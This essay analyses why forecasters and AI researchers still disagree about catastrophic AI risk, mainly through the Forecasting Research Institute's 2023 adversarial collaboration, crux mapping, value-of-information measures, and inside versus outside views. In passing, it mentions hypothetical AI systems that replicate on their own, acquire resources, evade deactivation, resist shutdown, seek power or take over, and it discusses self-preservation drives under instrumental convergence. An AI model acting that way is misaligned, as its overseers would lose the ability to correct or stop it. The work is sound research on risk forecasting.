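# Disagreements over AI risk that remain after the cruxes are mapped: worldviews, reference classes and whether evidence can settle them

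## Cruxes, conditional forecasts and what they leave over

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will kill most or all of humanity, or wreck civilisation beyond repair. Informed people's estimates of that risk for this century range from less than one in a million to more than 50%. Forecasters and AI researchers have tried to make the argument easier to resolve by breaking it into specific questions about the next few years. They hope that people can identify the facts they disagree on and then wait for the answers. They have found some of those questions, but most of the disagreement remains.

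The clearest case comes from a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks on each other's arguments. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The project defined an "existential catastrophe" as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population or output below a very low floor for a million years. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the median sceptic's 0.12%.

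Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. When the organisers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, each group's account of the other's case roughly matched the other's own. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

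In theory, such disagreements should not persist. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents must hold the same probabilities if they start from identical prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and the usual doubt about it, that real people do not start from identical priors. In practice, people often do not change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers a survey of scholars who had run joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

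### Cruxes and conditional forecasts

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question, here whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Crux mapping* means breaking a disagreement into cruxes and measuring how much of the disagreement each one accounts for. Crux mapping uses *conditional forecasts*. A conditional forecast is the probability a person would give to one event if they learned that another had happened.

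Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for the chance that a crux would resolve "yes" and for the risk of catastrophe if it did. They calculated the risk after a "no" themselves, because a person's present forecast has to be the average of the risks after "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each. Someone who now puts the risk at 22.9%, gives the crux a 31.5% chance of "yes", and would raise the risk to 30.5% after a "yes" must put it at about 19.4% after a "no".

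A conditional forecast is easily mistaken for a claim about cause and effect. A forecaster might raise their estimate of the risk on learning that the US government had passed strict AI rules, not because the rules are harmful but because something alarming may have prompted them. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered this way, considering everything they could infer from the event about the world of 2030, so the forecasts are of little use for judging whether a given policy would help.

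Even so, the exercise forces people to state their starting beliefs. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karger, an economist and co-author of both studies, complains that policy debates about AI rely on forecasts of this kind while hardly anyone says what they believe at the outset.

How good is a given crux? A shocking answer matters little to someone who is nearly sure it won't come. The median sceptic would have gone from about 0.1% to 1.3% on learning that AI systems had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, but gave that only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030. *Value of information* (VOI) takes the likelihood into account: it is how much one person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. Write p for the present forecast,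 c for the chance of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ for the forecasts after a yes and after a no. Then

VOI = c × KL(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × KL(p₀, p)

where KL(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The sum is also the improvement a person can expect in their log score, a rule that grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened.

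In one example from the report, a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives the crux a 35% chance of resolving yes. The forecaster would move to 28% on a yes and 15.7% on a no. With base-ten logarithms, the VOI is 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret on its own, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the VOI of a perfect oracle who tells the forecaster whether the catastrophe will occur. The result is 2.08%, which makes this a good crux by the standards of this debate.

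The researchers chose a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw formula still gives the larger move more than eight times as much weight. The smaller move scores higher only after each result is divided by the most that person could possibly learn.

### Blake and Yael

Whereas VOI concerns one person, *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question should, on average, narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. A positive VOD means the forecasts should converge, and a negative one means they should diverge. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI sets off an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely the explosion is. Learning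 whether it happened would remove almost all of their disagreement, so the VOD is 99.3% of its maximum.

The strongest convergent crux in the 2023 project was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. When pairs were ranked by the share of their disagreement this question would remove, the median pair was a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

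| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.28 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.20 |

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30.28 points and a no would narrow it to 19.20, so the expected gap depends on how likely a yes is. They disagree about that too, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.28 + 0.7783 × 19.20, or about 21.7 points. Resolving the crux would therefore reduce the 22.7-point gap by about one point on average, or 4.6%.

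Rosenberg and colleagues print slightly different figures: an expected gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. Rounding is too small to account for this. The likely explanation is that they do not measure disagreement in percentage points at all. They describe it as what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's view if the other is right, which is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added up. For two forecasts p and q that simplifies to

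disagreement = (p − q) × log(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

The formula reproduces a worked example in their appendix, where forecasts of 60% and 1% give a disagreement of about 1.28. For Blake and Yael it gives 0.493 now and 0.466 in expectation, a fall of 5.3%. The printed 21.48 therefore seems to come from cutting the 22.7-point gap by 5.35%, which is a share of the logarithmic measure of disagreement. A difference of a fifth of a point shouldn't change anyone's view of AI, but readers who apply the 5.35% to percentage points will be a little off.

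The expected narrowing of one point comes entirely from the pair's disagreement about the crux itself. Blake stays near 0.2% whatever the answer. Yael's forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes, average to the current 22.9%, as any coherent forecaster's must, so Yael still expects a gap of 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is about half as likely and therefore expects Yael to drift down to about 21%. Two people who give a crux the same probability cannot expect its answer to bring them closer on average, on either scale. This is a fairly severe limit on crux mapping, which can account for a disagreement only where people differ about the crux and also let that difference affect their view of the risk. Blake differs from Yael about the crux, but Blake's view of the risk barely depends on it.

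### What is left over

*Residual disagreement* is the part of a disagreement that the mapped cruxes do not explain. The best question anyone found leaves about 95% of Blake and Yael's disagreement unexplained. That remainder includes at least two more mundane factors besides a clash of worldviews.

One possible source of the remaining disagreement is cruxes that nobody asked about. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas, then collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and forecasts of about an hour on four questions. All but one had a deadline of 2030, seventy years before the outcome in dispute. The organisers also asked about each crux separately. No participant gave a forecast for a world in which METR finds dangerous abilities, AI systems start to write and deploy better AI, and governments fail to react, so the combined effect of several answers is unknown. Adding up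 the percentages for separate cruxes would not help, since the cruxes are surely correlated and nobody measured how much.

Some cruxes were also lost because of how the questions were worded. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it had a VOI of zero for the median member of each group. One participant objected that everything depended on who judged what counted as a demonstration, so a better-worded question might have had a higher VOI.

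The forecasts are also noisy. The organisers asked the concerned group twice about two increasingly deadly AI incidents. The median forecast of catastrophe, given a yes, was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so a yes went from being a reason for alarm to a reason for comfort. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Correcting a typing error in one sceptic's opening forecast raised the figure in the published table a thousandfold. Another sceptic admitted to using "very little in the way of logic" when adjusting the number of zeros after the decimal point. Yael's baseline is 17.5% elsewhere in the report, 5.4 points below the figure in the calculation above, and that gap is several times the effect of the crux.

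People also predict their own future reactions poorly. Concerned participants mostly expected their estimates to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies, but several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

Some of the scatter may come from people answering different questions with the same kind of number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die on which one face certainly bears a star and three others might. One in six is a reasonable answer if you are asked how confident you should be of rolling a star, and four in six is reasonable if you are asked whether a star could come up. The paper argues that uncertainty about AI comes much more from ignorance than from chance. If so, a low forecast and a high one may sometimes describe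 the same state of knowledge. This could account for some of the factor of 160, though it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of it.

The disagreement that remains after unasked cruxes and noise is a difference in *worldview*, meaning how people reason about any unfamiliar future, whether or not AI is in it. They differ in which kinds of evidence they trust, where they look for precedents, and how they think institutions behave under strain. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. For the sceptics, it is that something will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned, it is that humans would carry on comfortably beside something cleverer than themselves. Neither side is missing a fact that the other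 could supply. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes the same divide. Sceptics tend to expect gradual change in a resilient world, while the concerned expect abrupt shifts, and the two groups differ over humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate.

Nobody knows how much of the 95% is due to worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldview differences from what participants wrote and said and did not measure them separately, though in principle one could. Better questions should shrink the share due to unasked cruxes, and repeated forecasts should average out much of the noise. A worldview difference should also show up when the same people argue about quite different subjects, and the researchers would like to test this.

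Four disputes of this sort recur in the debate over AI. The first is how much forecasts should rely on the record of similar past cases and how much on the particular causes at work in this one. The second is which past cases AI resembles, since the spread of earlier technologies and the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived suggest very different forecasts. The third is how much confidence to place in a long chain of abstract reasoning when no one has yet checked its steps against experience. The fourth is whether societies notice new dangers and act on them before it is too late.

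## What the 2023 adversarial collaboration explained and what it did not

The 2023 project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022 with 169 participants. Superforecasters and specialists failed to persuade each other in that tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear and biological threats, but by a much smaller margin. The two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035, but an AI did so before either date.

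Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for anyone to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams had tailed off.

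The Institute designed the follow-up partly to test these complaints. The organisers picked eleven sceptics from the tournament who had all put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. For the concerned side, they wanted AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, each participant held a fortnightly video call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, essays on how AI could transform the world, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median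 concerned participant 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues published their report in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025. The forecasts in the 2024 report all date from April and May 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
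| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, with six members lowering their forecasts and none raising them. Only one of the six seems to have changed their mind about the arguments, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Three attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

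The strict definition of catastrophe could have inflated the gap, since a person may expect AI to kill billions but leave too many survivors to meet the definition. So the organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The ratio between them is smaller on this question, falling from more than 160 to 32, but the gap widens from 20 to 31 percentage points. On either measure, they disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive.

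Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or disagree about how the world works in ways that go well beyond AI.

### Understanding the other side

In the closing survey, a sceptic with the alias Kim summarised one of the concerned group's arguments, which is that even if humans could deploy advanced AI safely, they won't, because they aren't doing so now. Stella, from the concerned group, summarised a sceptical argument, which is that the case for AI risk relies on long reasoning and vague concepts without direct evidence, and that arguments of this type are often wrong. Neither summary is a caricature, and seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group. Some participants still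 complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

In one notable mismatch, sceptics asked for the best arguments for concern were much more likely than the concerned to mention precaution, the idea that an extreme danger deserves attention even if it is improbable. Precaution can justify acting on a small risk, but it is no evidence that the risk is large. Some sceptics accepted the argument themselves. One thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". A disagreement this large about the forecast therefore need not mean an equally large one about what to do.

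Rosenberg and colleagues claim only "moderate evidence" that misunderstanding isn't the cause of the disagreement, which seems right. Listing an opponent's three best arguments is easier than reasoning from them, and the organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched. Still, the complaint about the tournament was that superforecasters had not engaged with the case for AI risk, which is hard to say of participants who spent 80 hours on it.

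### What 2030 could settle

The camps expected very different things of the next few years, but often did not think the difference mattered. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. The question had no value of information for the median member of either camp, meaning that learning the answer would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe.

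The reverse happened with alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The median forecaster in each group gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would have a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. If that happened, the median concerned forecast of catastrophe would have dropped to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not have changed. Two common questions in the public debate, whether US growth would average 4% or more and whether AI would become as partisan an issue as the environment, also made no difference to the median forecaster on either side.

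The question about METR's tests was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The next best question led for seven. Either answer would move nearly everyone in both groups in the same direction, towards more worry if the dangerous abilities were found and less if they were not. Finding them would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic gave this only a 1% chance of happening. Most of the expected convergence comes from the more likely result, that nobody finds them and the concerned participants' estimate falls slightly, to about 22.8%.

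Sceptics could not coherently have expected to move much more than this. A person's possible future forecasts must average out to their present one, so someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above. Even an open-minded sceptic who starts that low should expect only a small change.

Dividing by the most that each person could learn accounts for this, and the sceptics then look no more stubborn than anyone else. The median sceptic's own best question was about 9.5% as informative as an oracle, and the median concerned participant's about 5.3%. However, the best question differed from person to person. As groups, the concerned most wanted to know about alignment research and war between major powers, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power, so each group would often learn little from answers to the other's questions.

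### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would have changed their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would by then put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and would have moved their own forecast to 1% if it happened. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance. The group's median forecast would have fallen to 6% if it happened and risen to about 32% if it did not.

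Of the nine sceptics who considered whether alignment researchers would change their minds about AI risk, seven would not have changed their own forecasts either way. Gus (an alias) explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they could not convince Gus now, they might not do so by changing their minds later, though it would depend on their reasons. The answer should therefore push the camps further apart. Riley's forecast of 30% would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while the sceptic Claire's would stay close to zero either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so the expected gap between their forecasts grows from 30 points to about 33. The concerned participants gave somewhat more weight to the other side's authorities than the sceptics did, but they too gave more weight to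 their own.

Tribalism may explain some of this, but a question about what trusted people will think in 2030 also covers every event and argument that could reach them by then, so it should score well even among forecasters who feel no social pressure. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than conformity and leave it to future work to separate the two. For the sceptics, the question was also close to one about whether they themselves would change their minds, since nine of the eleven were superforecasters. Whatever the reason, a panel of experts could not easily settle the argument, because each side would want to choose the panel.

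### Over a thousand years

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing human extinction (deliberately, by accident or through people's use of it), halving the world's population, or bringing people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

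| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The bottom row leaves a 30% chance of a bad outcome for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, so the ratio between the two groups falls from more than 160 to about 1.3. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.

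Rosenberg and colleagues call this substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer horizons and a broader set of harms. It is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the two groups have different harms in mind. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5 points, nearly half of their 35%. The sceptics' medians add up to 0.06 points out of 7.6%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, twice the concerned group's figure, but they think extinction this century is very unlikely. There is also little reason to trust anyone's forecast for the year 3000, since questions in one large comparison involving superforecasters stayed open for an average of 214 days.

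The participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said "never". Although the sceptics expected AI to beat people at nearly everything by 2100, they argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. Some thought AI might run short of useful training data. Others thought societies might develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or by choice. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned.

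Part of the 405-year gap may come from how participants interpreted the question. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that faithfully served their interests, or if people slowly turned themselves into artificial minds. Two participants who answered that differently could imagine the same future and give dates centuries apart.

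### Worldview and its rivals

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement largely to differences in worldview. They present this as a set of observations rather than a detailed analysis, but the answers to the crux questions fit it fairly well, especially the idea that the two camps trust theory to different degrees. A theoretical solution to alignment would have greatly changed the concerned group's forecast but not the median sceptic's, whereas a demonstration of dangerous abilities would have multiplied the median sceptic's forecast by ten. People who accept different kinds of evidence would answer this way, but other causes could produce much the same answers.

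The simplest explanation is that nobody asked the right question. A large disagreement between people doesn't make a really good crux unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that it does, because if such a crux existed "they would already disagree less". Yet the researchers' own imaginary pair, who put the risk at 1% and 40%, would agree almost completely once they knew whether AI had set off an economic explosion. Real people may not be like that pair, but the size of their disagreement can't show that they aren't.

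Loose wording may have weakened the METR question too. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that one of its criteria was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers to meet. James, a sceptic, noted that a yes could mean the models only barely had the abilities. People can therefore interpret the same answer differently. Told only that an AI has resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding off a government, while someone who doesn't may picture a technicality. Worldview then affects the conditional forecast itself, so subtracting the cruxes from the disagreement does not isolate the effect of worldview.

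The subtraction is harder still because the forecasts were unstable. The concerned group's answers about METR shifted between rounds, as their answers about deadly AI incidents had. Their median chance of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. Their median risk after a yes rose from 20% to 25%, and after a no from 12% to 22.8%, so the gap between the two shrank from eight percentage points to about two. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the top few questions kept their high ranks when they allowed for chance, so METR's tests probably do matter more than most topics, but the 5% figure is much less secure than the ranking.

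Recruitment is a more serious problem. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, which explains the size of the gap, and selection may also partly explain why it lasted. The sceptics had all been through months of argument in the tournament and had given forecasts below 1% there, so the follow-up began with people whom one round of persuasion had failed to convince. The concerned participants came largely through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. Eleven people from one network have probably read much of the same material and talked to many of the same people, so they should count as fewer than eleven independent opinions. The tournament partly makes up for this because it was broader and less selective, though shallower, and the two sides stayed apart there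 too.

The camps were less uniform than their medians suggest. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried of the concerned at 2.4%, much closer to each other than to the medians of their own groups. Members of the same camp also disagreed about what events would mean. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned all gave higher probabilities (15% to 75%) than the sceptics (0.1% to 11.2%), but six of the concerned thought such growth would lower the risk of catastrophe and five thought it would raise it. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that powerful AI had arrived.

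Personality might matter as well. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and kept up with their email, which the Forecasting Research Institute takes as a hint that they may be more conscientious. This is weak evidence about why anyone believes in AI risk, especially since superforecasters are practised at answering forecasting questions on time. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned would score higher on openness to experience. Social incentives could also discourage people on either side from changing their minds. A researcher could find it awkward to stop worrying about AI when surrounded by colleagues in AI safety, as could a forecaster admired for sober judgement who began to worry about it. The project was not set up to measure either pressure.

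Lastly, the participants had no experiment to run. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, one scholar said joint studies had shown when their own intuition held and when a collaborator's did. Several others said their theories had developed even though neither side had won. Opponents in psychology can often design a test and have the result within a year or two. The participants in the AI project could only trade arguments about 2100 and estimate how future evidence might affect their views. The lack of a test may explain some of their failure to converge, and they might have shifted if they'd had something to measure.

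None of these rival explanations seems strong enough to replace the worldview account, because the contrast between theory and demonstration appears in the rationales, the best cruxes and the surveys.

### Sceptics who have not read the case

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives a simpler explanation for scepticism among AI experts: many don't know the safety literature. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that might escape control.

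Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract understates their knowledge by reporting that only 21% had heard of it. People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

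Field suggests that some scepticism stems more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the correlations give this only limited support. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment. Roughly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the vocabulary and worry about AI, and even a group that small can produce a modest correlation by itself. Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea. About half of all respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what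 instrumental convergence means.

Field also ran a small experiment that tests the theory more directly. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants' answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and each read for only a few minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

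The 2023 sceptics are a better test of whether long exposure to the case for AI risk changes people's minds. They read the case, questioned its advocates, restated it competently and kept their views. Unfamiliarity may well explain why a busy machine-learning researcher is unconcerned, but it can't explain why sceptics who know the case well remain unconvinced, and they are the ones who matter for the disagreement that remains.

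### Arguments made on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse existing interviews instead of recruiting participants. They studied what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.

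The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic conclusion about existential risk with a pessimistic one, and used the models to look for premises that could not both be true. They were most interested in root disagreements, those that would remain if the two guests settled all their others. If guests disagreed evenly about everything they mentioned, each type of premise would make up the same share of the disagreements as of the arguments, but the shares differed.

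| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. Optimists and pessimists mostly accept each other's facts but disagree about how AI will develop and what will cause what. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

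Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 collaboration also found little sign of a moral conflict. This is weak support, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked for probabilities and did not include moral values among their four explanations. The podcast study itself provides better support. When the researchers applied the same method to AI companionship, values made up a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises. The sample was too small for this difference to be statistically reliable, but the result suggests that the method can detect disagreements about values when they exist.

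The study is limited because one host chose all the guests, people don't always say in public why they believe something, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover the labelling of disagreements. The researchers expect evidence to narrow disputes about forecasts and causes more easily than disputes about values. But the 2023 forecasters agreed that their dispute was about what AI would do, and they still expected the answer to their best question to remove only about 5% of it by 2030.

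The labels can also hide a worldview. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. In a separate episode, Yampolskiy replied in effect that an existential risk allows no second chance. The models classed both premises as facts, so they recorded a factual disagreement about whether the historical pattern applies to dangers that nobody can recover from. No survey of past technologies could settle that, because people can only conduct one if humanity has survived every technology it covers.

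## Inside and outside views

LeCun took an *outside view* of AI, a forecast based on the record of similar past cases (the *reference class*). Yampolskiy took an *inside view*, a forecast based on the causes and details of the case itself.

The distinction grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. They found that people planning a task tend to neglect how similar tasks turned out, and they thought this might be the main source of error in forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman, who was on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert admitted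 that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He thought the present team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools made little use of the curriculum.

The expert had known about the earlier teams all along. He simply hadn't thought of them while he was picturing the work ahead.

Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, sets out a procedure called *reference-class forecasting* to prevent this. The forecaster chooses a set of past projects, large enough for meaningful statistics but similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison. The forecaster then finds out how often each outcome occurred in that set and places the new project within that distribution, without having to foresee what will go wrong. Suppose a city's engineers expect a metro line to cost 1 billion. Flyvbjerg,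 Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, cite a study of 44 urban rail projects that ran 45% over budget on average, and at least 60% over in a quarter of cases. The city should expect to pay about 1.45 billion, and should set aside 1.6 billion if it will accept only a one-in-four chance of overspending. In 2004, the British government decided to use the method for large transport projects.

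### What the evidence covers

There is strong evidence that people plan badly. In one set of experiments that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, psychology students made "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their theses, but 70% took longer. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. A study of 44 chemical plants found that construction cost more than twice the first estimates. In Flyvbjerg's own transport data, cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

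Most of this evidence shows that ordinary forecasts do badly, not that reference-class forecasts do well. None of the several hundred transport forecasts Flyvbjerg had reviewed used a reference class. The direct comparisons come from psychology experiments. New college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. Others who first had to think about their own and their peers' entrance scores rated themselves about 20% lower, which was closer to the truth but still too high.

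People have done all these tasks many times and kept records of them. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method may miss extreme outcomes "that lie outside all historical precedents", and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Human extinction would be an outcome without precedent. Planning research is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone's worry about AI, although the lack of a precedent doesn't make the worry more likely to come true.

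The research also shows that people are systematically too optimistic about their own plans, but it is unclear whether correcting for this should raise or lower a forecast of AI risk. A company that expects to build human-level AI in three years will probably be late, but so will the researchers who expect to know how to control it by then. Correcting for the planning fallacy means pushing both dates back, and the risk depends on which moves further.

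### A label for many methods

By 2021 people who worried about AI were using "outside view" to mean much more than reference-class forecasting. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the uses he had heard in hundreds of conversations. People used the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and averaging several methods by feel. They also used it when they simply felt that something was improbable or sounded too much like science fiction.

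"Inside view" had become just as loose. People used it for deferring to a few trusted people, but called deferring to many an outside view. Extending a trend also counted as an outside view, but it became an inside view if someone explained why that trend was the right one to extend. Kokotajlo listed under both terms Ajeya Cotra's model of when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

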